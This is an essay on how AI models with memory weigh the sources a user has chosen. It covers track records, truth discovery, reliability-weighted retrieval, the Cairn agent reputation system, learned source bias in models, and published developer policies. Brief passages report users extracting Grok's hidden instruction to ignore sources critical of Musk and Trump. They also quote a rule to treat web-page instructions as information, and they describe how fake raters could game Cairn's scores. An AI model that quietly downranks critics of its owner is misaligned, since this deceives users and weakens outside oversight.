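Suppose the user is considering stopping a prescribed migraine drug because the health site reports good results for the supplement. The user chose the site freely, and the three medical pages contradict it.

The assistant should still open the site and report its figure, since the user asked it to look there, but its own estimate should follow the better evidence. It should say in the answer itself that it checked the site because of a stored request, that the site's figure is four days and the medical pages' figure is one, and why it follows the medical pages. It should add that the supplement figure is not a reason to stop a prescribed drug without talking to the prescriber. A link in a settings panel would not be enough, because the user needs to know this before deciding about the drug.

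If the user had restricted the search to the health site, the assistant might find only the figure of four. It can respect that choice, but it should attribute the figure to the site, say that a stored restriction kept it from checking elsewhere, and offer a wider search.

A badge like Google's does less than this. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Preferred Sources Label In AI Mode Citations* asked whether Google showed a labeled link because the searcher had chosen the site, or would have shown it to anyone. The badge looks the same in both cases. This hardly mattered when the choice affected only the label. Now that favorites also affect which links appear, a user can't tell whether a page is there on its merits or because of their own settings.

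Users would soon stop reading long explanations if they appeared under every answer, though. The assistant could include them only when the stored choice changed the conclusion or when the chosen site disagrees with the rest of the evidence. To check whether the stored choice changed the conclusion, the assistant would also have to work out the answer without it, which takes extra computing but seems worth it on medical questions.

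### When the choice is years old

A user's choice of source can also become outdated. The publisher may sell the site, dismiss its medical editor or start filling it with low-quality articles, while the stored memory stays the same. Suppose the site was right 90% of the time when the user chose it, and each year there is a 10% chance that its reliability falls permanently to 60%. After five years, there is a 41% chance that it has declined, and its expected reliability is about 78%. The site's endorsement then raises the probability that the supplement works to only 47%, rather than the earlier 69%, so the assistant should no longer think it probably works.

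Google's instructions explain how to remove a chosen source but mention no expiry date or reminder to review the list. This is tolerable for sports news, where a reader soon notices that a site has become dull, but worse for medicine, where an inaccurate page can be as readable as an accurate one.

The assistant should tell the user when they chose a source and what the choice was for. "You followed this site in Discover in 2026, before follows affected AI answers" is much more useful than "you added this site in 2026". If the old choice would affect the answer to a serious question, the assistant should set it aside, answer from the evidence it has now, and ask whether the user still wants it to check the site first. A user who says yes is only asking the assistant to look there, so it shouldn't treat the reply as evidence that the site has been accurate.

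## The case for remembering which sources have proved right

If a user's choice of a site is no evidence that the site has been accurate, the evidence has to come from checking what the site said. Some people would let stored memories change an assistant's trust in a source only when they record the results of such checks. The stored line "treat this health site as a trusted source" would then have no effect, but an assistant that had found an air-quality feed wrong on three separate days would remember the errors and trust the feed less.

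### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a well-known argument for relying on records of this kind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how people who can't judge a subject for themselves could reasonably believe one of two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence they might have:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
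- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. They may notice that one expert answers every objection and another doesn't, but a polished speaker can give the same impression. Agreement among experts means little if they all follow one leader, and credentials mostly show that established experts agree with the person they certified. An expert's interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a review of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a novice will have trouble noticing a bias that a whole field shares.

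Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Even when novices can't answer a question themselves, he argues, they can sometimes check an expert's answer later. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it runs after the repair. If each question has many possible answers, luck is unlikely to explain why someone keeps getting them right.

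This solution needs memory, because a prediction and its outcome come at different times. An assistant that forgets every conversation may read a forecast on Monday and a rainfall report on Tuesday without connecting them. Goldman concedes that jurors can't collect the track records of expert witnesses. An assistant with persistent memory could have collected them before the question came up. This is probably the best argument for letting memory hold trust entries at all.

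### From a record to a number

The simplest method is to count right and wrong answers. The raw percentage is a poor guide when there are few of them, since a source that has been right once out of once would stand at 100%. The usual remedy is to start every source with a few imaginary answers. If it starts with two right and two wrong, then after *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones its estimated reliability is

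$$\hat{r} = \frac{a+2}{a+b+4}$$

A new source therefore starts at 50% and rises to 60% after one right answer. A source with eight right answers and two wrong ones gets 10/14, or about 71%, instead of the raw 80%.

Statisticians call this a Beta-Bernoulli model. It treats each answer as the toss of a biased coin (a Bernoulli trial) and represents what the assistant knows about the bias as a curve over the values from 0 to 1 (a Beta distribution). The formula gives the curve's average, and the curve's width shows how uncertain that estimate is. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, the reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 91%.

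The imaginary answers are an assumption that a designer can change. If the average health site is right 75% of the time, it makes more sense to start with three right and one wrong, and the same record then gives 79%. With more imaginary answers, each real answer changes the estimate less. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory shared by a company's coding assistants, in which users and assistants vote on each entry. The system adds ten imaginary votes to the assistants' votes and three to people's. In the paper's example, four votes in favor and none against raise an entry's score from 7.0 to only 7.71 out of 10, so a few accounts can't inflate it much.

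One number per source is often too coarse. Suppose the health site's ten answers included seven on drug doses, all right, and three on clinic opening hours, only one of them right. The formula gives 82% for doses and 43% for opening hours, so the overall 71% is misleading for both. Since three answers are very few, a sensible compromise is to start each subject from the site's overall figure instead of from 50%. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) avoids fixed subjects. It has a model that consults other models and estimates how reliable each of them is on questions like the current one, so an answer that proved right counts mostly toward similar questions.

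Records also go out of date. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) uses a forgetting factor that gives old evidence less weight than new evidence. The paper applies it to claims, but it works the same way for sources. A site with eighteen right answers and two wrong ones might have an estimated reliability of 83%. Under a new owner, it then gets three right and five wrong. The estimate falls to 72% if the assistant counts all the answers equally, or to 64% if it first halves the old counts. If nobody checks the site, halving the old counts lowers the estimate from 83% to 79%, and further halvings bring it closer to 50%. A source that nobody has checked for years slowly becomes an unknown source again, which seems right, but the assistant also gradually forgets rare, serious errors.

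### When sources disagree

Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time answers yes to a question, and two sources that are right 60% of the time answer no. A majority vote gives no. But if the sources are independent, and each is equally reliable whichever answer is true, then under Bayes' rule each vote should have the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. The two that are right 60% of the time have weights of 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so the weighted answer is yes. Starting from even odds, the probability that yes is correct is 80%. It would take six independent sources at 60% to outweigh the one at 90%. A source that is right half the time has no weight, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its yes is a reason to answer no.

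The result can change when a question has more than two possible answers. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, assumes that a source that gets a question wrong picks one of *n* wrong answers at random. The weight then becomes ln(*nr*/(1−*r*)). With ten wrong answers, the 90% source has a weight of 4.50 and the two 60% sources have a combined weight of 5.42, so the pair now outweighs the better source, because two sources would rarely pick the same wrong answer by chance. Real mistakes tend to cluster around popular errors, so the pair's agreement is usually somewhat weaker evidence than this calculation implies. Still, an assistant can't settle every disagreement by remembering which source ranks higher.

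All of this assumes independence. If six sites reprint the same press release, they look like six votes, which is enough to beat the 90% source. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule why they should count as one. Let *X* and *Y* stand for two sources affirming a claim *H*. Together they change the odds of the claim by the factor

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

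If the second source repeats the first, it is as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the repetition adds no evidence. This holds even for a source that repeats only 40% of what it reads, as long as it repeats true and false claims at the same rate. The second source adds evidence only if it would sometimes have caught the first one's mistakes.

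Copying between sites is hard to detect. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes methods that look for shared errors, since two sites with many of the same mistakes probably have a common origin. These methods fail when a site copies from an accurate one, because there are few errors to share. Dong and colleagues wrote that extending such methods to billions of web sources was still an open problem.

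Even a model that can see which reports are copies may count them again. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave small models sets of reports, each labeled as a new observation or a repeat. One version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had been trained only to give the right probability for individual sets. After eight repeats of old evidence, its estimate had moved by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, equivalent to a move from 50% to 73%. When the training also penalized the model for changing its estimate after a repeat, the shift fell to 0.09. So models can learn to largely ignore labeled repeats, but Huang and colleagues supplied the history of each report, and web pages seldom include it.

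### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Counting a source's right and wrong answers requires knowing which were right. Researchers in *truth discovery* try to estimate reliability without that knowledge. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, these methods share a circular principle: a source is reliable if it often gives true information, and information is probably true if reliable sources support it. A typical algorithm starts by weighting all sources equally. It works out the most likely answers, scores the sources against them, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

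In the survey's example, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two list Barack Obama's as Kenya and one lists it as Hawaii, so a majority vote gets it wrong. An algorithm can do better by weighting each source by the log-odds that it agrees with the majority. Five of the politicians have a majority answer. The Hawaii source agrees with it four times, which gives it a weight of 1.39. One Kenya source also agrees four times, but the other agrees only twice and gets a weight of −0.41, so the total for Kenya is 0.98. The algorithm therefore chooses Hawaii, and in the next round the Hawaii source has a perfect score and both Kenya sources have lost a point.

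The method found a minority answer, but it started from the majority's answers to everything else. If most sources are wrong about most things, it can rate them as reliable because they agree with each other. Li and colleagues cite a task in which 62% of the correct answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems. They also report that knowing even a few correct answers in advance can improve the results.

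Dong and colleagues applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion facts, such as people's nationalities, extracted from more than two billion web pages, and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. When they set the starting scores from known facts instead of using the same default for every source, the squared error of their main model fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The comparison may overstate the benefit because many of the test answers came from the same database as the known facts, but it suggests how much known facts help.

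The researchers also compared accuracy with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links, and found the two almost unrelated. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers then checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A record of accuracy can therefore identify good sources that a popularity ranking would miss.

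Earlier work had shown that the software misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the researchers had to estimate the two kinds of error separately. An assistant that misreads a correct page could likewise blame the site for its own mistake, so a good record would keep the passage as well as the verdict.

### Trust scores in retrieval-augmented generation

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a model answers from documents that a system fetches for the question, not only from what it learned in training. Assistants do this when they search the web. A basic system picks the passages that best match the question, whoever wrote them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, added truth discovery. Their system is two years old, but it shows the steps clearly:

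1. Before anyone uses the system, a model answers a set of test questions from one source at a time. A filter replaces answers that the source's documents don't support with "I don't know".
2. All sources start with equal weight. A weighted vote picks an answer to each test question, and a source's reliability is the share of its answers that match, leaving out "I don't know". The system repeats this until the weights settle.
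3. When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant passages.
4. The model answers from each of the four separately, and a weighted vote picks the final answer.

Relevance mattered a lot. With 1,000 simulated sources, using the four most reliable gave 69% accuracy, while using the four most reliable among those with relevant passages gave 77%. Using all 1,000 gave 78%, but the model had to process more than a hundred times as much text.

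Hwang and colleagues also tested their estimates on real people. Fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of one politician's collected claims true, and the system estimated 17.5%. It was less accurate for a social media account that shared breaking news, estimating 66% when the true figure was 74%, because there was less to compare recent posts with. The researchers expect similar trouble with specialized topics and warn that someone could hack a reliable account between updates.

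Other systems combine reliability and relevance in one score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies them. A page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a page with a relevance of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9, which scores 0.63. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of good passages among the top five from 48% to 72%. However, the reliability figures depended on the type of source, which makes them closer to a credential than to a track record, and the weak sources in this test were easy to identify from their labels.

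*Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) describes the closest thing to a memory of which sources proved right. Its system reads company news and regulatory filings and predicts whether a stock will do better or worse than the market would suggest. One, three and five trading days later, it compares the predictions with actual prices. It adds a point for the kind of source the model cited if the prediction was right, and a point against it if the prediction was wrong. The system keeps separate counts for news and filings, for each type of event and for each of the three periods.

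The counts have only a small effect on which passages the model reads. Eight points for a source and two against it add about 0.02 to a relevance score that runs from 0 to 1. Eighty for and twenty against add 0.06, the most the memory can add. This limit keeps a source's lucky start from deciding what the model reads. The memory still raised a measure of accuracy across rises, falls and neutral outcomes from 0.438 to 0.471 on 112,640 news items from 2021 to 2023. When the researchers shuffled the feedback, the accuracy measure was 0.441, so most of the gain came from learning which sources had helped. But a source could lose points because the model misread it.

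A system can also use reliability estimates after it has fetched the text. In BaRe-Mem, they change how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives each adviser's words, and they help decide whether the model should take advice at all. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with good advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy to ten percentage points below what it gets alone. If it gets 70% right alone, Feng and colleagues' rule has it take advice when its best adviser is at least 33% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 67% if the model gets 85% right alone.

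*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model handles advice the same way however reliable its source is, then how reliable the source must be to help depends on how good the model is without it. So no rule that considers only the source can be best for both strong and weak models. This is another reason to store a source's reliability as a number rather than as the word "trusted", since a source that helps this year's assistant could mislead a better one next year.

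### Who should share the record

Most of these systems don't keep a separate record for each user. The same is true of the University of Oxford's project *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity*, which ran from February 2025 to February 2026. It planned to map web domains and give each one a credibility score. The scores would start from the ratings of several nonpartisan organizations and change as the system assessed the domains' evidence.

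| System | What changes the score | Where the score is | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Agreement with a weighted vote | A list made before the system is in use | All its users |
| Zhao and Welsch | Stock prices | A table outside the model | All its users |
| Feng and colleagues | Verified answers | The memory of the model that asks for advice | That model only |
| *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* | Votes, age and details of the entry | The company's shared memory | The company |
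| University of Oxford | Accuracy of evidence and links between sites | A map of web domains | All its users |

Sharing records of source accuracy between users makes sense for most factual questions, because whether the air-quality feed was right on Tuesday doesn't depend on who asked. One user might check a site ten times in a year, which leaves its estimated accuracy anywhere from 46% to 91%. A thousand checks shared between users would narrow the estimate to within two or three points of the true figure. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) extends this idea to agents that belong to different organizations.

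A personal record is more useful for sources that few other people consult, such as a hospital's internal phone directory. It is also useful for matters of taste. Li and colleagues mention a truth-discovery method for such matters that scores sources according to the user's prior knowledge and preferences.

### Who decides which source was right

A source's track record is only as reliable as the checks behind it, so supporters of this view need a way to check claims that doesn't depend on the model. If the model checks them itself, it may rate sources higher for sharing its mistakes. A user's thanks or thumbs-up isn't enough either, because it may show only that they liked the answer.

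An assistant can check some claims against what happens. It can compare a forecast with the weather, a stock prediction with the share price, and a command from a documentation page with the result of running it. It can also check claims about sports results, delivery dates and opening hours. These checks still need care. A dry day doesn't prove that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong, so the assistant would have to check whether it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast. Code can run and still do the wrong thing. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, and Zhao and Welsch say that "trust" in their system means usefulness for prediction, not truthfulness.

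For many other questions, the assistant gets no such signal. Suppose the user takes the migraine supplement and has three migraine days the next month instead of four. Migraines vary from month to month, so this is almost no evidence of whether the health site was right about the supplement's average effect. A controlled trial could provide much better evidence, but the assistant would learn about the trial from another source. And no one will ever be able to directly observe what caused a war or whether a tax cut was worth its cost.

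Sometimes the assistant can use a third party, such as a fact-checker or an official drug label, to check whether a source was right. This is often reasonable, but in Goldman's terms it moves from track records toward the opinions of third parties. The stored record should therefore name the third party behind each verdict, so that the assistant can revise its counts of how often the source was right if that party proves unreliable.

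A source's record on questions that someone can check is only limited evidence about its answers to questions that nobody can check. The site's perfect score on drug doses is some evidence of careful editing, which might help with supplements too. But a source can earn a high score on easy questions. Of the 100 high-scoring sites that Dong and colleagues checked, 12 didn't have enough facts that were more than trivial. An example of a trivial fact is that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. Deciding which past questions are similar enough to the present one also takes some of the expertise that a novice lacks.

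The entry might therefore read "drug doses: seven right, none wrong, checked against official labels, last checked October 2026" instead of "treat this health site as a trusted source". The assistant could rely on that record when the user asks about a dose. If the user asks whether the supplement prevents migraines, the assistant should trust the site little more than a health site it has never checked.

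## The case for judging sources outside any one user's memory

The fourth view extends the idea of a shared record to every judgment about sources. It holds that memory may record what a user likes to read, but an assistant should give a source the same weight for all users. Outsiders should be able to see that judgment and the reasons for it, dispute it, and get it changed for everyone if they are right.

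Pooling checks makes the estimate of a source's reliability more precise, and a public rating is arguably fairer to the source. Suppose a faulty update leads assistants to store "do not trust this site" in forty thousand private memories. The site's editors can't see those entries, find out what the site supposedly got wrong, or appeal. A mistaken public rating could do as much damage at first, but the editors could find it and respond.

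A common judgment could come from the model's training, the developer's policy, professional raters, or a public record that many people maintain.

### Training

Every user of a model already gets the same set of judgments about sources, which the model learned in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) calls these *latent source preferences*, meaning learned tendencies to favor some named sources even when the content is the same. The researchers tested twelve models from six providers on news outlets, research venues and online shops. In direct tests, they asked a model which of two sources was better. In indirect tests, they showed it two articles with the same meaning under different source names and asked, for example, which had the higher journalistic standards. They then ranked the sources by how often the model chose each one.

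The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text from the web may explain this. Later training matters too, since two models built on the same version of Llama, one by Meta and one by DeepSeek, had markedly different preferences.

Some of these preferences look like useful knowledge. In one setup, the model chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. It chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. When two texts say the same thing, the source's name is the only evidence for choosing between them, so it is reasonable to favor a medical journal on a medical question.

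Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but 53% under its handle on the social network X. Models also reacted differently to a source's age depending on whether the text gave the number of years or the founding date. The rankings models gave when asked directly often differed from those in the indirect tests, so asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to find out.

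Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles had a large effect on the choices, even though the articles differed from one another. Articles with a right-leaning perspective were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

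Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little, and sometimes made their bias stronger. Instructions worked better in a test with Amazon sellers, where GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to focus on price, up from 48%. Getting a model to use a criterion may be easier than getting it to ignore a name, but the sellers were also obscure, so the model had little to ignore.

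These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and most are small. The larger ones had stronger preferences, so current models probably still have them, though they may be better at ignoring a name when told to. The study measured preference, not accuracy, so it can't show which rankings were mistaken.

Khan and colleagues call for controls that let users adjust or override these preferences, which is closer to the case for user choice than to the case for a common judgment. They don't say whether the preferences are good or bad overall. An override helps the person who sets it, but everyone else still gets the original ranking. A publisher that ranks low has nowhere to appeal, and nobody can tell it why it ranks low. The researchers checked whether outlets ranked higher if their names often appeared in training text with the phrase "journalistic standards", but this didn't explain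 the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite high counts, and CNN and the BBC ranked high despite low counts.

### Developer policy

A developer can write down its rules for judging sources, which at least lets people challenge them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, briefly covers sources. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should show "appropriate skepticism" toward content from low-quality or unreliable sources. It should also treat instructions in a web page or document as information rather than commands.

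The passage doesn't say which websites are unreliable or how to tell. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* mentions supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice, which might be more specific. Without such detail, the rule depends on the model's own judgment of site quality, which comes mostly from training.

OpenAI's Model Spec has the same gap. The 2025 version called for models to use reliable sources on factual questions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October 2026 revision similar in philosophy and practice. The revision covers memory much more fully. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should use memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026),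 a German article, quotes the rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization.

That last sentence comes close to the view in this section, since a stored liking for the health site could make the answer about migraines worse. But these rules cover when to use a memory, not how to rank websites.

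The Model Spec also ranks conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. KIberblick explains that a preference the model has inferred from context can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. So if a developer tells the model which sources to use, an inferred memory can't change that. This is helpful when a hospital builds an assistant and tells it to follow the hospital's manual, but dangerous if the developer has something to hide.

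In February 2025, users asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to show its standing instructions and found one to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval.

One line in Grok's instructions had changed which sources it could use for every user, on a question about xAI's owner. Users found the line quickly because they could get Grok to show its instructions. If xAI had trained the same preference into the model, outsiders would have needed tests like those of Khan and colleagues to detect it. In May 2025, after another unauthorized change, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. By July, they included an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. That instruction was official and public, so people could criticize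 it, but xAI still decided whether to keep it.

OpenAI offers more ways to object. It has released the Model Spec into the public domain and says it has held pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also cites a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. However, OpenAI pays some publishers to use their content, so it has a commercial tie to some of the sources its models have to judge.

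Policies can also change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and the next major revision followed on October 29. Frequent changes let a company correct mistakes, but publishers and users have to keep checking the current rules. Checking may not be enough, because KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

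### Professional raters

Developers could instead buy ratings from a specialist firm such as NewsGuard, which the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018. Its staff score news and information sites on nine pass-or-fail tests worth 100 points in total. A site earns 22 points, the most for any test, for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content, and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. The other tests cover corrections, headlines, the separation of news from opinion, and openness about owners, editors, authors and advertising. Staff contact a site for comment before failing it on a test, and NewsGuard publishes its reasons with the score.

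The total score can mislead an assistant that is checking whether a claim is true. By these weights, a site that repeatedly publishes false content but passes the other eight tests gets 78, while a site that publishes nothing false but fails all four tests of openness gets 75. The assistant should trust the second site more, so it would need the results of the separate tests. Even those results describe the site as a whole and don't show whether its drug doses are more reliable than its diet advice.

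In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings of news sites and found that they agreed closely. The scores are therefore less likely to reflect one firm's carelessness or quirks, though all the raters could share a bias.

Many American conservatives think source ratings are biased against the right. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, reported that the ratings firm NewsGuard gave left-leaning outlets much higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with NewsGuard and accused the firm of taking part in a "censorship cartel". Trump chose him to lead the commission a few days later. NewsGuard replies that its tests are apolitical and that some conservative outlets score higher than their liberal competitors. Complaints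 have also come from outside the conservative movement, including from Consortium News, an antiwar site that sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023.

The gap in average scores can't settle the dispute, because either biased raters or a real difference in how often the outlets publish falsehoods would produce one. A few high scores for conservative outlets don't settle it either. Having the raters score articles with the outlets' names removed or swapped, as Khan and colleagues did with models, would be more informative. The dispute does show that a rater can be pressured through threats to the companies that buy its ratings.

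### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of several hundred sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. Anyone can question a source on a public noticeboard. A source normally qualifies for the list after two significant discussions or one formal request for comment, which usually lasts about a month. An editor who took no part in the discussion then summarizes the outcome, weighing the arguments rather than just counting votes. The main ratings are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, and deprecated, which means editors should almost never cite the source. Each entry links to the discussions behind it.

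Editors who have new evidence or a new argument can start another discussion. If they think the summary of the last discussion misrepresented it, they can ask other editors to review the summary. They use the same procedure to upgrade a source as to downgrade one. The list also marks an entry as stale when editors haven't discussed the source on the noticeboard for four calendar years, whereas a user's stored favorite site may never be reviewed.

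Wikipedia's editors rate articles from the technology site CNET as generally reliable up to October 2020, when a marketing company bought the site. They are more cautious about articles from the next two years, and rate those from November 2022 onward as generally unreliable, because CNET had begun to publish AI-written articles, many of which contained errors. An assistant that had stored "CNET is a trusted source" in 2019 would have missed both changes. The editors also rate some outlets by subject, with one entry for Fox News on politics and science and another for the rest of its news.

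The list has limits as a guide for assistants. Its editors judge whether a source is good enough to cite in an encyclopedia, not how often it is right. Most local newspapers and specialist journals have no entry, and its absence isn't evidence for or against their reliability. The editors are also a self-selected group. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, argued in 2025 that the list shuts out conservative outlets and that Wikipedia should abolish such blacklists. The links at least let readers judge that complaint entry by entry, although anyone who disagrees with an entry still has to persuade the editors who take part.

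### Cairn

Wikipedia's procedure takes weeks of human argument, which is far too slow for the millions of tools and data feeds that AI agents might use. In September 2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* introduced Cairn, a system in which agents rate sources. An agent looks up a source before using it and afterward submits a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with an optional written explanation. A rating based on direct use counts fully, and one based on inspection alone counts half. Cairn treats minor variants of a web address as one source. It also keeps every rating in a log, so an agent can read the evidence behind a score.

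The arithmetic is a version of the Beta-Bernoulli count, starting with one imaginary right answer (α = 1) and one wrong one (β = 1). A perfect rating adds 1 to α, the worst possible rating adds 1 to β, and ratings in between add something to both. Everything above the starting values halves every three days. If *n* is the evidence that remains, α + β − 2, then

$$\text{score} = c\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} + (1-c)\cdot\frac{1}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+3}$$

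Cairn reports the confidence, *c*, with the score, so an agent can tell an unrated source from an average one. One terrible rating lowers a new source's score from 0.50 to only 0.46. Ten perfect ratings on the same day raise a new source's score to 0.82, but without further ratings it falls to 0.72 after three days and is nearly back to 0.50 after a month.

That rate of forgetting suits a data feed that may break overnight, but it is too fast for a medical journal, whose reliability doesn't become unknown just because no agent has used it since last month.

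In simulations, the scores for unreliable agents were, on average, within about 0.02 of how often those agents were right. The system also caught 95% of agents that began honestly and later started giving wrong answers. But it depends on an honest majority. When nearly half the raters were slanderers who gave every other agent a zero, the system flagged almost all the honest agents as bad. Two perfect ratings are enough to lift an unknown source above Cairn's default confidence threshold for recommendations, so someone who can create many raters has an obvious way to manipulate the scores. The paper acknowledges that fake identities remain a fundamental threat.

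Less intuitively, the researchers also found that the system identified liars poorly when agents refused to deal with anyone whose score was below a threshold, because nobody was producing fresh evidence against the liars. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.07 under that rule, compared with 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favored partners with high scores without excluding anyone. A shared record therefore needs someone to keep checking the sources that everyone else avoids.

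Warnings can also be hard to find. In a test on 894 real tasks, Cairn's search listed the source an agent had used among its first five results 72% of the time for most sources, but only 34% of the time for those with mainly negative ratings. An agent that searches by task could easily miss the warning, though it would see the bad score if it looked up the source by name.

The simulations had a known right answer, which real use often lacks. In a field test on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a model rated three comments each from 5,000 agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity, and a second model's ratings were largely similar. This suggests the ratings captured something other than popularity, but two models can agree and both be wrong. When an agent rates a website, a small model usually reads the request and part of the result. It can detect that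 a feed returned an error, but it can't verify whether a supplement prevents four migraine days a month.

### How the options compare

| Origin | Accuracy | Who can challenge it | How someone could capture it | Fit to local needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts to the subject, but also to superficial details such as a handle | Nobody can look up the reasons | By shaping the training text or the later training | Poor for little-known sources |
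| Developer policy | Depends on the model's judgment when the rules are general | Anyone can object to published rules, but the company decides | By changing a line in the instructions | Good when a hospital or firm writes its own |
| Professional raters | Scores the whole site, mixing truthfulness with openness | Sites can respond, but the firm decides | By pressuring the firm or its customers | Mostly news and information sites |
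| Wikipedia's list | Rests on argued evidence, without error rates | Anyone with new evidence | By organizing enough committed editors | Few local or specialist sources |
| Cairn | Good in simulation with an honest majority | Any agent with a key can add a rating | By controlling about half of the ratings | Good for obscure tools, if others use them |

A public record seems the best of these for a contested source, because it is the only kind that lets people outside a company both see the evidence and add to it. The editors of Wikipedia's list examine evidence carefully but don't keep counts. Cairn does, but its counts come from raters whose competence and honesty are unknown. A better public record would keep dated counts from named checkers and let anyone contest them.

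The developer still matters in every row, because it decides which record the assistant reads. xAI could have chosen a ratings firm that marked down Musk's critics, then said it was merely following outside experts. A developer that uses a shared record should therefore publish which one, how much weight it gives the ratings, and any exceptions it makes.

A shared record probably won't cover a hospital's manual or a regional newspaper's reports on council meetings. Personal or workplace memory could fill these gaps without overruling a shared rating where one exists. The drawback is that a neurologist who knows a journal's public rating is out of date would have to submit evidence and wait. But if they are right, the correction would also reach other doctors and patients.

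### One error for everyone

Critics of shared ratings worry that a single mistake would mislead everyone. Suppose a shared rating of a site is wrong 5% of the time, and a judgment stored in one user's memory is wrong 20% of the time. If a million users rely on their own stored judgments, and the errors are independent, about 200,000 of them will be wrong about the site. A shared rating would mislead only 50,000 people on average, but it has a 95% chance of misleading nobody and a 5% chance of misleading all million.

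Whether a shared rating or private memories work better depends on how harm grows with the number of people misled. If harm grows in proportion to that number, the shared rating is four times better, but if it grows with the square of the number, private memories are slightly better. The second assumption is plausible for some questions. A false report that misleads a fifth of voters may not change an election, and people who get different answers can compare them and notice that something is wrong.

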